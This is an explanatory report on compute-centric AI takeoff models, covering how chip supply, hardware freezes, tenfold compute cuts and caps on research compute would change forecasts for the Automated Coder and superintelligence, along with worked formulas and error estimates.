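Tom Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model for *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations, and describes this work in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Epoch AI later built its own model, *GATE* (2025), which has a similar core and covers the whole economy.

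Both models divide work, including AI research, into many tasks. AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. Its work adds to human labour, and labour and experiment compute together determine research effort. Research effort raises software efficiency, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Better software raises effective compute, which automates more tasks. Both models estimate the effective compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain.

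Davidson's best guess was that AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as to do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. In the median simulation, developers close that gap in three years. Recent growth would close it in 3.4 years without any acceleration, since training compute has grown about fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, making effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales, closing the gap would take 4.6 years.

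With its original settings, Davidson's model forecast artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything people can) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that with newer data, the model's median forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also gives a date of 2034 for GATE at GATE's median settings.

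Both models let the supply of chips change. In the Full Takeoff Model, hardware research increases the computing power that a dollar buys, and AI can automate that research too. Hardware holds progress back when chip improvements get harder to find or when companies stop raising their spending. GATE also includes hardware research, but it adds adjustment costs, which make new capacity more expensive the faster the industry expands. A sudden rise in demand would therefore partly push up prices instead of producing more chips. For illustration, if every doubling of the stock of chips within a year raised the price of a chip by 20 per cent, quadrupling the stock would raise it by 44 per cent.

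### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote AI 2027, published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. It models one leading developer and takes that developer's chip supply from a separate projection. It splits research labour into coding, which implements experiments, and research taste, the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The developer divides its compute in fixed proportions between training, experiments and automated coders.

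A comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, by a reader who had discussed the model with its developers, sets out its equations. In these equations, coding labour combines many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the tasks AI can't yet do limit the total. If AI did half of the tasks in unlimited quantity and human coders moved to the rest, coding labour would rise 2.8-fold, and it would rise 32-fold if AI did 90 per cent of them.

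Coding labour and experiment compute, C, then determine experiment throughput, X:

X = [α × (C^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α) × (L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

This is the constant-elasticity production function with two extra exponents. The exponent of 0.5 on labour is a parallelisation penalty, so having a hundred times as many coders helps only as much as having coders who work ten times as fast. The exponent of 0.65 gives experiment compute diminishing returns as well. The ρ of −0.155 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.87, so labour and compute are weak complements.

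Research taste, T, multiplies throughput to give research effort, which raises software efficiency, S:

research effort = T × X

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

As before, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Effective compute, the product of S and training compute, then determines how many coding tasks AI can do and how good its taste is.

The values for experiment throughput come from estimates of how research would change if human researchers had ten times the compute or unlimited coding labour. The developers' 90 per cent interval for research with unlimited coding labour runs from 2 to 201 times today's pace. The logarithmic midpoint is 20, which would make α about 0.63 if today's compute and labour both count as 1. With those values, 1 per cent more experiment compute raises throughput by about 0.41 per cent now, and would raise it by 0.65 per cent if coding labour were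 unlimited.

### Why better taste keeps helping after coding stops

The table shows what extra coding labour achieves at these values when experiment compute stays the same:

| Coding labour | Experiment throughput |
|---|---|
| 10x | 1.5x |
| 100x | 2.1x |
| 10,000x | 3.9x |
| 1,000,000x | 6.0x |
| unlimited | 20x |

A developer whose AI did 90 per cent of coding tasks would run experiments only about 1.8 times as fast. Each further tenfold increase in labour adds less, because finished code can't run until chips are free. In *How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute*, a simulation of reduced hardware, progress likewise depends almost entirely on experiment compute once automation is nearly complete.

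The equations put no such ceiling on research taste. A developer that doubles the value of its average experiment doubles its research effort, even if it runs the same number of experiments. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. AI at first replaces only the researchers with the worst taste, so the developer's average taste rises slowly, then much faster once AI surpasses most of the staff.

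Taste could therefore sustain an explosion on fixed hardware. Better software improves AI's taste, and better taste speeds up software research. Let m be the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. With compute and coding labour fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m is greater than β, which the developers call a taste-only singularity.

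With Eli Lifland's settings, if only research taste improves, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20 per cent longer than the last in the median simulation. The doublings get shorter in 38 per cent of simulations. If the first doubling took six months and each one after it took 30 per cent less time, all the doublings would fit within 20 months, though some limit on intelligence would eventually stop them. If each doubling instead took 20 per cent longer than the last, the third alone would take almost nine months.

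The result depends on treating taste as a multiplier. If an experiment can yield only so much information, as sceptics argue, the shortage of chips should eventually limit the gains from better taste, just as it limits those from better coding. Evidence on taste is limited. In a survey of 12 people, a given increase in ability raised the value of research by about the same proportion near the top of the human range as across the whole upper half. That supports the model's exponential scale for people, but nobody has measured taste beyond the human range. On that scale, AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable. The reader who summarised the equations had no idea whether this was realistic.

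### The hardware built into the forecasts

In the model, the leading developer's compute grows more slowly in later years, as chip production, investment and energy become harder to expand. This slowdown affects both the date of automation and the speed of progress afterwards. When the same reader changed one setting so that full automation of coding arrived later, the time from automation to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. One of the model's developers thought the main reason was that compute was growing more slowly by then.

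A comparison with the forecasting model behind AI 2027 shows how much hardware moves the dates. Using Lifland's median settings, the older model gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a slightly more demanding milestone than full automation of coding. The December 2025 model gave December 2031. The developers attribute the five years roughly as follows:

| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
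| Less help from AI before the milestone | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the developer's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute as an input to software progress | 1 year |
| Other revised settings | 1 year |

Hardware therefore accounts for one to two years of the delay. The older model treated labour as the only input to software progress, so it greatly overestimated how fast a developer with many agents and few chips would progress.

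The fixed division of compute is probably less realistic. An AI company whose agents were waiting for experiments would move chips from agents to experiments, but the model doesn't allow for this. One of the people who built the model pointed out that under an ideal split, a chip would be worth the same in either use, and he doubted that the model's split met this condition. Letting the company adjust the split would make automation more useful, though it is unclear by how much.

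The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added explicit training runs to its forecasting model. Earlier versions applied every software improvement immediately, whereas a real developer has to train a model with the new methods before benefiting from most of them. The change made very fast takeoffs less likely. The hardware projection had not changed since December 2025, although Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, now expected more spending on AI infrastructure.

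### Forecast dates

The main milestone is the Automated Coder, AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters start from the model's result for their own settings and then adjust it for anything they think the model misses. The table gives their median dates:

| Published | Forecaster | Model output | Overall view |
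|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Daniel Kokotajlo | 2029 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Eli Lifland | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo | – | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Eli Lifland | – | mid-2030 |

Lifland's adjustment in December allowed for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. He was also very uncertain overall, giving a 10 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085. Kokotajlo added a year partly out of caution, although he intuitively expected the milestone in less than five years.

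The April dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives one median for each forecaster. These medians are probably overall views, because the update puts Lifland's previous median at early 2032, much closer to his overall view in December than to the model's output. Both forecasters moved their dates earlier, mainly because METR's time horizons had been doubling faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80 per cent time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. None of the stated reasons involved a change in chip supply.

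Time horizons are hard to convert into these dates because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. By mid-2026, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simplest version of this method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift required for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in the spring of 2028.

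The current level of uplift is hard to measure. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because engineers who expected the most help from AI were less likely to take part. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is probably too high. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would add a year to the forecast. Unlike the full model, which includes compute, the simple version has no term for hardware, so it assumes that whatever has sustained the trend, including growth in compute, will continue.

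The AI Futures Project also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. Its forecasts based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo saw as a reason for slightly more confidence. The agreement is only modest evidence, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been biased towards their existing views.

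In that update, Kokotajlo's overall forecast was a month earlier than the model's. Halstead's settings gave a 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60 and 80 per cent because the model's forecast seemed overconfident. According to a reader's comment on the update, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away, so no later than early 2029.

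METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and uses deliberately conservative assumptions. It gives a later date for a more demanding milestone. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99 per cent of AI research and development is late 2032. In most simulations, research output grows 300 to 3,000 times by 2035. But leading developers may not be able to sustain that compute growth until 2032, because OpenAI and Anthropic could be using most of the world's chips by around the end of 2029.

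### AI 2027's compute budget

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, shows what a developer with automated researchers might do with its chips. The leading company in the scenario has 250,000 H100e on average in 2024 and 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. The last column below applies the 2027 shares to the 15 million:

| Use | Share in 2024 | Share in late 2027 | H100e in late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
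| Experiments | 4% | 35% | 5.3 million |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 22% | 3.3 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 20% | 3.0 million |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% | 2.0 million |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 0.9 million |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% | 0.6 million |

At the end of 2027, the company runs about 600,000 copies of its AI researchers, each with an average of about 9 H100e of compute for experiments. The forecast keeps the share of compute used to run the researchers at 6 per cent because more copies would leave too little hardware for their experiments. For the same reason, the share for experiments rises almost ninefold. Because the company also has 60 times as many chips, experiment compute grows more than 500-fold in three years.

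The forecast's starting allocation makes that growth look larger than it would probably be. Romeo Dean, who wrote the forecast, calls the allocation a best guess, and Denain and Wu later estimated that OpenAI's final training runs took only about a tenth of its research and development spending in 2024. Some of the 40 per cent assigned to training runs was probably used for experiments. If experiments took 20 per cent of the company's compute in 2024 (a figure chosen for illustration), raising their share to 35 per cent would less than double it, and experiment compute would grow about 100-fold. A developer can move chips to experiments only if they are now used for something less important.

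Customers have also used a larger share of compute than forecast. The predicted share for 2025 was 30 per cent, but OpenAI's customers used about half of its compute. Anthropic was closer to the forecast in the first half of 2026, when its paying and free users accounted for at most 34 per cent, compared with a predicted 28 per cent.

In the scenario, AI makes research 2,000 times as fast by the last quarter of 2027. If unlimited coding labour raised experiment throughput 20-fold, research taste would have to supply another factor of 100 to reach that speed. In the AI Futures Model, that would require taste about 11 standard deviations above the median human researcher's.

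### Checking the production forecast

AI 2027's forecast has the world's stock of AI chips growing 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. It multiplies growth of 1.65-fold a year in the area of chips produced by 1.35-fold growth in performance per unit of area. The table compares its path with figures based on Epoch AI's counts of chips sold:

| End of year | AI 2027 forecast | Based on Epoch AI's counts |
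|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.5 million | about 7 million |
| 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| 2026 | 40 million | 50–60 million, if recent growth continued |
| 2027 | 100 million | – |

The forecast for 2025 looks accurate partly because it started from too high a stock and then assumed too little growth, and these errors offset each other. The forecast had the stock roughly doubling that year, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. If the stock reached 50 to 60 million in 2026, it would need to grow by a factor of only 1.7 to 2 in 2027 to match the forecast of 100 million.

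If the forecast of 18 million available H100e counted only chips that researchers could use, it was too high, because 12 to 16 million were running at the end of 2025.

AI 2027 and Epoch AI measure chips in nearly the same units. AI 2027 uses total processing performance, which multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at 8 bits, the precision on which Epoch AI's unit is based. The two measures can differ for a chip whose 4-bit speed is more than twice its 8-bit speed, because total processing performance may then be based on the 4-bit speed. AI 2027 also leaves out chips with less than about a quarter of an H100's performance, but they make up little of the recent total.

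The forecast was close on the leading company's hardware. It put the average for 2025 at 1 million H100e. OpenAI's hardware grew from 400,000 or 500,000 H100e at the start of the year to 1.74 million at the end, which averages slightly under 1 million if growth was steady. If it grows fourfold again in 2026, the average for that year would be about 3.8 million, compared with a forecast of 4 million.

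### Faster chipmaking, cheaper research and pauses

The AI Futures Model leaves out any increase in chip supply due to AI, though automated engineers could design better accelerators, and robots or better-run factories could make more of them. The Full Takeoff Model and GATE include automated hardware research, but their creators don't claim that they describe progress accurately after AI research is fully automated. AI 2027's compute forecast allows only a small effect, raising the performance of an average chip in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100.

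Lifland corrects for this omission by hand. In December 2025, his model gave a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. He raised this to 60 per cent, mainly because of hardware and wider economic automation. He raised the one-year chance only from 26 to 30 per cent, which makes sense because chips and fabs have long lead times.

The model also treats the nature of research as fixed, even as labour becomes abundant. A developer with millions of agents and too few chips could shift to work that needs more thought and less compute, such as better scaffolding. Forethought's interviewees suggested this, and Lifland lists it as another reason to expect faster progress than the model shows. The ceiling on coding labour could then be higher than 20, because researchers would drop the projects most limited by compute. How much higher depends on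 whether this less compute-intensive work keeps yielding improvements, which nobody has tested at that scale.

Deliberate pauses could delay progress even when hardware is plentiful. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August 2026, most of the freed chips went to other models. In the AI Futures Model's terms, a restriction like this mainly reduces training compute for the strongest model and leaves much of the experiment compute in use. If a developer postponed its next final training run by two months but continued its experiments, software efficiency would rise about 20 per cent during the delay, at its usual threefold annual growth. The delayed model would therefore be better than the one originally planned.

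A pause that also stopped experiments and internal agents would delay progress more. Software efficiency would not improve while new chips kept arriving, so the developer would resume with more hardware but the same methods. The extra hardware could help it make up some of the lost time, but experiments that depend on one another's results would still have to run in sequence.

Before the mid-2026 update, some of the forecasters assumed there would be no deliberate slowdown, although the project's documents implied that the dates allowed for one. Since the update, all of their forecasts have assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The dates are therefore earlier than the forecasters would give for the real world, and a six-month pause would not by itself prove the forecasts wrong.

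Pauses also make the forecasting model harder to calibrate. It takes the current rate of progress from public measures such as Epoch AI's capabilities index, which omit AI systems that companies withhold for safety reasons. The published trend would slow even if research inside the company had not, and a forecaster who relied on that trend would predict dates that are too late.

The model includes explicit training runs, which let forecasters estimate the effect of policies that limit compute for AI development. The forecasters added these runs while preparing *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario that they recommend but do not predict. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay is much longer than the roughly two-year gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for the Automated Coder.

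## What a freeze or cut in hardware would do to progress

Hardware could stop supporting faster AI research because the fleet grows more slowly, stops growing or shrinks. The table follows an invented developer that starts with 1 million H100e:

| Case | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Growth continues at 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 million | 6.3 million |
| Growth slows to 1.5-fold a year | 1.5 million | 2.3 million |
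| Growth stops (a freeze) | 1 million | 1 million |
| The developer loses nine-tenths of its chips (a tenfold cut) | 0.1 million | 0.1 million |

Whitfill and colleagues studied slower hardware growth, which slows progress proportionally in their model. The AI Futures Model's developers have used it to estimate the effects of a freeze and of a tenfold cut.

### A freeze in 2027 or 2029

One analysis used the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), with Kokotajlo's settings, to simulate stopping all growth in experiment and training compute on a chosen date. Its milestones are the Automated Coder and superintelligence, which the model defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

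| Growth stops | Automated Coder arrives | Time from then to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |
| start of 2029 | March 2031 | about 4 years |

With the 2027 freeze, full automation of coding takes about twelve years from the freeze instead of three, or about four times as long. With the 2029 freeze, it takes 2.2 years instead of 1.2, less than twice as long. A freeze only stops new chips from arriving, so in 2029 the developer would keep the compute it already had, including between four and nine times as much experiment compute as in 2027.

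The nine-year delay therefore depends on a default date that Kokotajlo has since abandoned. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave his median for the Automated Coder as mid-2028. On that forecast, a freeze at the start of 2027 would come only 18 months before the milestone, which is closer to the 2029 case. If the freeze doubled the remaining time, the Automated Coder would arrive around 2030 rather than 2039.

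### Why software slows down gradually

The modeller also reconstructed the fourfold figure by hand. Surveys and interviews suggest that ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times the coding labour raises it two- to threefold. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and human labour about twofold, and in the model both slow by 2030. At those rates, extra compute raises research effort by 30 to 55 per cent a year and extra labour by 10 to 20 per cent. Hardware therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth in research effort.

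After a hardware freeze, research effort keeps growing at about 30 per cent of its old rate. Software progress continues at its old pace at first because the developer still has all its chips. It then slows as ideas get harder to find and research effort no longer grows fast enough to compensate. With these numbers, the model's software equation gives software growth of 76 per cent of its old rate after one year, 55 per cent after three and 34 per cent after twelve. The average over the twelve years is about half the old rate.

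Larger training runs supplied roughly half of progress, and a freeze would end that contribution. Software supplied the other half, and if it improved at half its former rate, overall progress would fall to about a quarter of its old pace. The split between software and training compute is uncertain, though. If training compute had been growing fivefold a year and software efficiency threefold, software would account for only 41 per cent of progress, and the freeze would slow progress about fivefold.

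This calculation ignores automation. AI agents would add labour after the freeze, but in the model no amount of coding labour can raise research effort more than about 15-fold. The modeller thinks these two omissions roughly cancel out.

A twelve-year freeze would also require factories to keep making replacement chips, because chips wear out within a few years. If production stopped altogether, the freeze would become a cut.

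### Adding up effective compute as developers spend it

A tenfold cut at the end of 2025 would have taken OpenAI from 1.74 million H100 equivalents to 174,000, less than half of what it had a year earlier. It would have kept its best models and everything its researchers had learned. In a 2026 analysis, one of the AI Futures Model's developers estimated that a cut of this size makes progress about 6 times slower in the median case, with an 80 per cent interval from 3.5 to 8.

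The sixfold slowdown is relative to a freeze, not to continued growth, so it comes on top of any slowdown from the freeze itself. In both cases the developer's hardware stops growing at some milestone, but in one the developer also loses nine-tenths of its research and development compute. If a freeze stretched the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence to four years, as in the 2029 run, a tenfold cut might stretch it to about 24. This estimate is rough because the two results come from different versions of the model.

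The analysis required changing how the model calculates effective compute. The AI Futures Model, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE all multiply a developer's accumulated training compute by its current software efficiency. But a cut reduces the FLOP the developer can spend each year, not the compute it has already accumulated. Multiplying the accumulated total by today's efficiency treats old training runs as if they had used today's methods.

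Suppose a developer spends 10 units of training compute in the first year at a software efficiency of 1. Efficiency then doubles, and in the second year the developer either keeps its hardware or loses nine-tenths of it:

| | After year one | After year two, full hardware | After year two, tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total training compute × current efficiency | 10 | 20 × 2 = 40 | 11 × 2 = 22 |
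| Each year's compute × that year's efficiency | 10 | 10 + 20 = 30 | 10 + 2 = 12 |

Under the usual method, effective compute more than doubles in the year after the cut, even though the developer does hardly any training. Most of that gain comes from counting the first year's run as if it had used the better methods. If only the 1 unit of new training is credited with those methods, effective compute rises by 2 units, or 20 per cent.

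Dividing the accumulated total by ten instead would be the opposite mistake, because the developer would still have its best model and could go on improving it and using it for research. The division would cut effective compute from 10 to 1 overnight, as if the developer had lost that model and had to retrain it on the smaller fleet.

### Deriving the slowdown

Let T be the training compute a developer spends per year, S its software efficiency and E its effective compute. Adding up effective compute as the developer spends it gives:

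dE/dt = T × S

The rate of AI progress, g, is the percentage growth rate of effective compute:

g = T × S ÷ E

A tenfold cut in T immediately makes g ten times smaller. But software keeps improving, so T × S now grows faster than E, and g recovers. The recovery ends when effective compute and software grow at the same rate.

To find the slowdown at that point, compare the reduced developer with one whose hardware is merely frozen, at the moment each reaches the same capability. N is the number of times slower the reduced developer is progressing. Because it has done its recent training with a tenth of the hardware, it needs better software to get to the same capability. Call its software advantage q. Since E is the same for both, the equation for g gives:

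N = 10 ÷ q

The growth rate of software is research effort divided by S^β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the cut reduces research effort by a factor of f, the reduced developer's software grows more slowly for two reasons. It has less effort to spend, and it is further along, where discoveries are harder:

N = f × q^β

Replacing q with 10 ÷ N and solving for N gives:

N = f^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

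If ideas never get harder to find, β is 0 and N equals f, so progress slows only as much as research effort does. If they get harder extremely fast, N approaches 10, because the developer can't make up for lost hardware with better software. With an f of 3.2 and a β of 1, N is the square root of 32, or about 5.7. The developer with less hardware then reaches the same capability with software about 1.8 times as efficient as the other developer's.

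Research effort falls by less than a factor of ten because a developer would drop its least promising experiments first. Extra care also saves chip time, and Forethought's interviewees expected AI labour to remove subtle bugs from experiments. The survey answers used in the freeze calculation give an f of about 2.5 today. In the AI Futures Model, f rises to about 4.5 when coding labour is unlimited and experiments depend almost entirely on chips.

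| Fall in research effort (f) | N at β = 0.5 | N at β = 1 | N at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 3.2x | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 4.5x | 5.9 | 6.7 | 7.7 |

The simulations produce similar results. With median settings, N stays between 5.2 and about 6 whatever the capability level at the time of the cut, and is about 5 for a cut two years before the Automated Coder. Most of the spread in the estimates comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. Past progress is the main evidence about β. If research effort has been growing steadily at 1.6-fold a year, threefold annual software growth implies a β of about 0.4, and tenfold growth implies 0.2.

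### Where the formula could mislead

The formula describes progress after the recovery, and progress is slower in the first months. Suppose software efficiency and effective compute are both growing at a rate that would triple them in a year, f is 3.2 and β is 1. Effective compute would grow about 2.7-fold in the first year of a freeze but only 13 per cent in the first year after a tenfold cut, which is about eight times slower on a logarithmic scale.

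The analysis also treats all of a developer's training as one continuous run that never restarts from scratch. Some improvements, such as a new architecture, require a restart, and a run that used to take three months would take 30 months on a tenth of the hardware. A real cut would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the model estimates.

Another assumption is that each percentage cut in experiment compute reduces research effort by the same percentage, down to a tenth of its current level. This is nearly true in the model during an intelligence explosion, when experiments are the main limit, but it is a less safe assumption today. No developer has lost nine-tenths of its chips, so the estimate of f is based on what researchers say would happen.

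The timing of a cut also matters. A reader of the analysis separately modelled a 90 per cent loss of the leading developer's compute combined with an attack on the chip supply chain. In this scenario, an early attack delayed superintelligence by about 7.5 years, and one shortly before the final model would have finished training delayed it by six months.

### Protecting research at customers' expense

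The sixfold estimate assumes that experiments, agents and training runs all shrink tenfold. A developer that lost nine-tenths of its chips could limit the cut to its research by turning customers away. The illustrative company in Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) uses 64 per cent of its compute to improve its models and 19 per cent to serve customers. If it put every remaining chip into improving its models, its compute for that research would fall from 64 per cent of the original fleet to 10 per cent, a 6.4-fold cut.

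With a β of 1, progress slows about 4-fold instead of 5.7-fold when 6.4 replaces the 10 in the formula. This assumes that research effort falls with the square root of compute, as an f of 3.2 implies for a tenfold cut. A developer that had been using half its compute to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025, would face only a fivefold cut in research compute and a slowdown of about 3.3-fold. It could lose half its fleet without reducing its research if investors replaced the lost revenue.

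Protecting experiments at the expense of training runs works much less well. Suppose the illustrative company had split its research compute evenly between experiments and training (ignoring agents, for simplicity). Dividing the remaining chips evenly gives the fourfold slowdown. Giving four-fifths of them to experiments cuts experiments fourfold and training 16-fold, which brings the slowdown back to a factor of 5.7.

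### Moving chips from research to customers

Governments or companies could also cut research compute while the stock of AI chips keeps growing. Larsen and Dean propose that AI companies publish audited figures for how they use their compute and then limit the share that goes to improving their models. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year, and say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

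The cap would cut the illustrative company's research compute 4.3-fold. If the cut were permanent and the fleet never grew, the formula would give a threefold slowdown. But a company whose fleet quadruples every year would regain its original research compute after about a year, and one whose fleet grows 2.5-fold a year would need about 19 months. A delay of roughly a year is therefore plausible, although the company would have missed some discoveries in the meantime.

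The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, considers a much tighter limit, under which companies would have to use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for published safety research once they had an Automated Coder. That leaves 5 per cent for making models more capable, and the proposal assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5 per cent would. Even requiring companies to use all their compute for customers would not stop progress completely, because they could generate training data in advance and their staff could still find ways to make inference more efficient.

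A fixed limit on hardware delays progress most while AI is still relatively weak. If progress is accelerating, three advances might take 12, 6 and 3 months without the limit. If the limit makes each take four times as long, it adds 36, 18 and 9 months, so more than half of the delay comes before the first advance. The AI Futures Project would prefer the delay to come later, when the risks are greater and more capable AI could help with safety research.

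## How uncertain the estimates are

A developer's experiment compute is the product of five factors, and companies disclose few of them. The table gives the main evidence for each factor and an invented but plausible error for a well-documented developer. An error of 1.3 means the true value probably lies between the estimate divided by 1.3 and the estimate multiplied by 1.3.

| Factor | Main evidence | Illustrative error |
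|---|---|---|
| World operating stock | Inference from chip sellers' revenue and prices, plus an assumed delay before chips run | 1.3 |
| Developer's share | Company disclosure (OpenAI, xAI), a rival's leaked memo (Anthropic) or mostly guesswork (Google DeepMind, Meta) | 1.25 |
| Share for research and development | Anthropic's prospectus, press reports on OpenAI | 1.2 |
| Share of that for experiments | Outside estimates of final training runs, guesses for the other uses | 1.3 |
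| Utilisation | Outside researchers' assumptions | 1.5 |

### From chips sold to chips running

Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running, depending on the delay between sale and operation. It has little detailed evidence about this delay, which also varies with the hardware. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations for months after cloud companies received the servers.

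Applying a typical delay to every chip can also give the wrong total if some chips wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost immediately. If the stock of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, 60 per cent of it is running at any time, but applying a one-year delay to every chip would give 40 per cent.

The delay matters this much because sales are growing so fast. Each quarter of delay reduces the operating stock by about 20 per cent if annual growth is 2.5-fold, compared with about 10 per cent if it is 1.5-fold. When growth is steady, the operating stock grows at the same rate as the stock sold unless the delay changes. For example, if the delay lengthened from one quarter to two during a year in which the stock sold grew 2.5-fold, the operating stock would only double.

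### What companies reveal

A single disclosure can greatly improve an estimate. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. The next month Amazon put the number at 1.4 million. Epoch AI had good evidence, including satellite images, for about a million chips on two campuses, but it had to guess how many Amazon had installed elsewhere.

The excess of 1.1 million chips equals about 0.7 million H100e. That was less than 5 per cent of the world total but about 60 per cent of Anthropic's fleet. Anthropic is by far the largest outside user of Trainium. An error that hardly affects the world total can therefore make an estimate for one developer badly wrong. Estimates for Chinese developers have the same problem with Huawei's chips. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about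 800,000.

OpenAI and xAI have disclosed enough about their data centres to keep the uncertainty fairly small. The evidence on DeepMind conflicts. Google says half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but hasn't specified whether that means half of the power, the money or the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40 per cent of Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. If both figures are right, only 10 per cent was left for DeepMind's consumer products, search and advertising, which seems too little. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind's share of Google's fleet runs from 32 to 67 per cent.

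Differing definitions add to the error. The estimates change by perhaps 10 to 25 per cent depending on whether they include the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A researcher who takes the capacity from a source that includes these chips and the research share from one that excludes them will overestimate research compute.

Anthropic's prospectus and OpenAI's accounts limit the error in the research and development share to a factor of about 1.2. The share for experiments is much less certain. For 2024, AI 2027's compute forecast implies that experiments used about 6 per cent of a leading developer's research and development compute, while Denain and Wu's figures for OpenAI allow up to 90 per cent. No public data show where in this range the true share lies.

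Epoch AI does not model utilisation in its estimates of developers' fleets. The table's error of a factor of 1.5 matches Denain and Wu's range for utilisation in pre-training, 15 to 35 per cent of peak speed. One of their ranges for reinforcement learning, 1 to 10 per cent, implies an error of a factor of about 3.

### Combining the errors

If the five errors are independent, some will probably be too high while others are too low, so the combined error is smaller than their product. For errors that multiply, the usual rule is to take logarithms, square them, add them up and take the square root:

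ln(combined error) = √[(ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.25)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.3)² + (ln 1.5)²] = 0.62

The combined error is a factor of e^0.62, or about 1.9. If the estimate for experiments were 500,000 H100e after allowing for utilisation, the true figure would probably be between about 270,000 and 930,000.

If a developer discloses its capacity in chips, the first two factors drop out and the combined error falls to about 1.7. OpenAI disclosed power instead, and converting power to chips has an error of about 1.3, so its combined error is about 1.8. Knowing utilisation exactly would help more, reducing the combined error from the original 1.9 to 1.6. The rule gives most weight to the largest error, so improving estimates that are already good barely reduces the total. An error of 2 in the experiment share, instead of 1.3, seems realistic and would raise the combined error to 2.4.

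Errors that share a cause can combine into a much larger error. If all five estimates were too high, their errors would multiply to a factor of 3.8. That is unlikely, but some of the errors probably do share a cause. For example, Anthropic's accounts group its staff's everyday use of Claude with research. Someone who overlooks this will overestimate the share for research and development, and may also overestimate the share for experiments.

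Other errors cancel. Suppose an analyst knows the size of one developer's fleet well and divides it by an estimate of the world stock to get the developer's share. If the stock estimate is too high, the share will be too low by the same factor, so multiplying the two still gives the right fleet size.

### Errors in the amount and errors in growth

An error in the estimate of today's hardware stock shifts a forecast by a fixed amount of time. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a twofold error shifts the forecast by about nine months. For a developer whose fleet quadruples every year, the shift is six months. The effect may be even smaller, because many forecasting models measure compute relative to the present and take the current rate of progress from other data, so a constant error in the number of chips doesn't change their forecasts.

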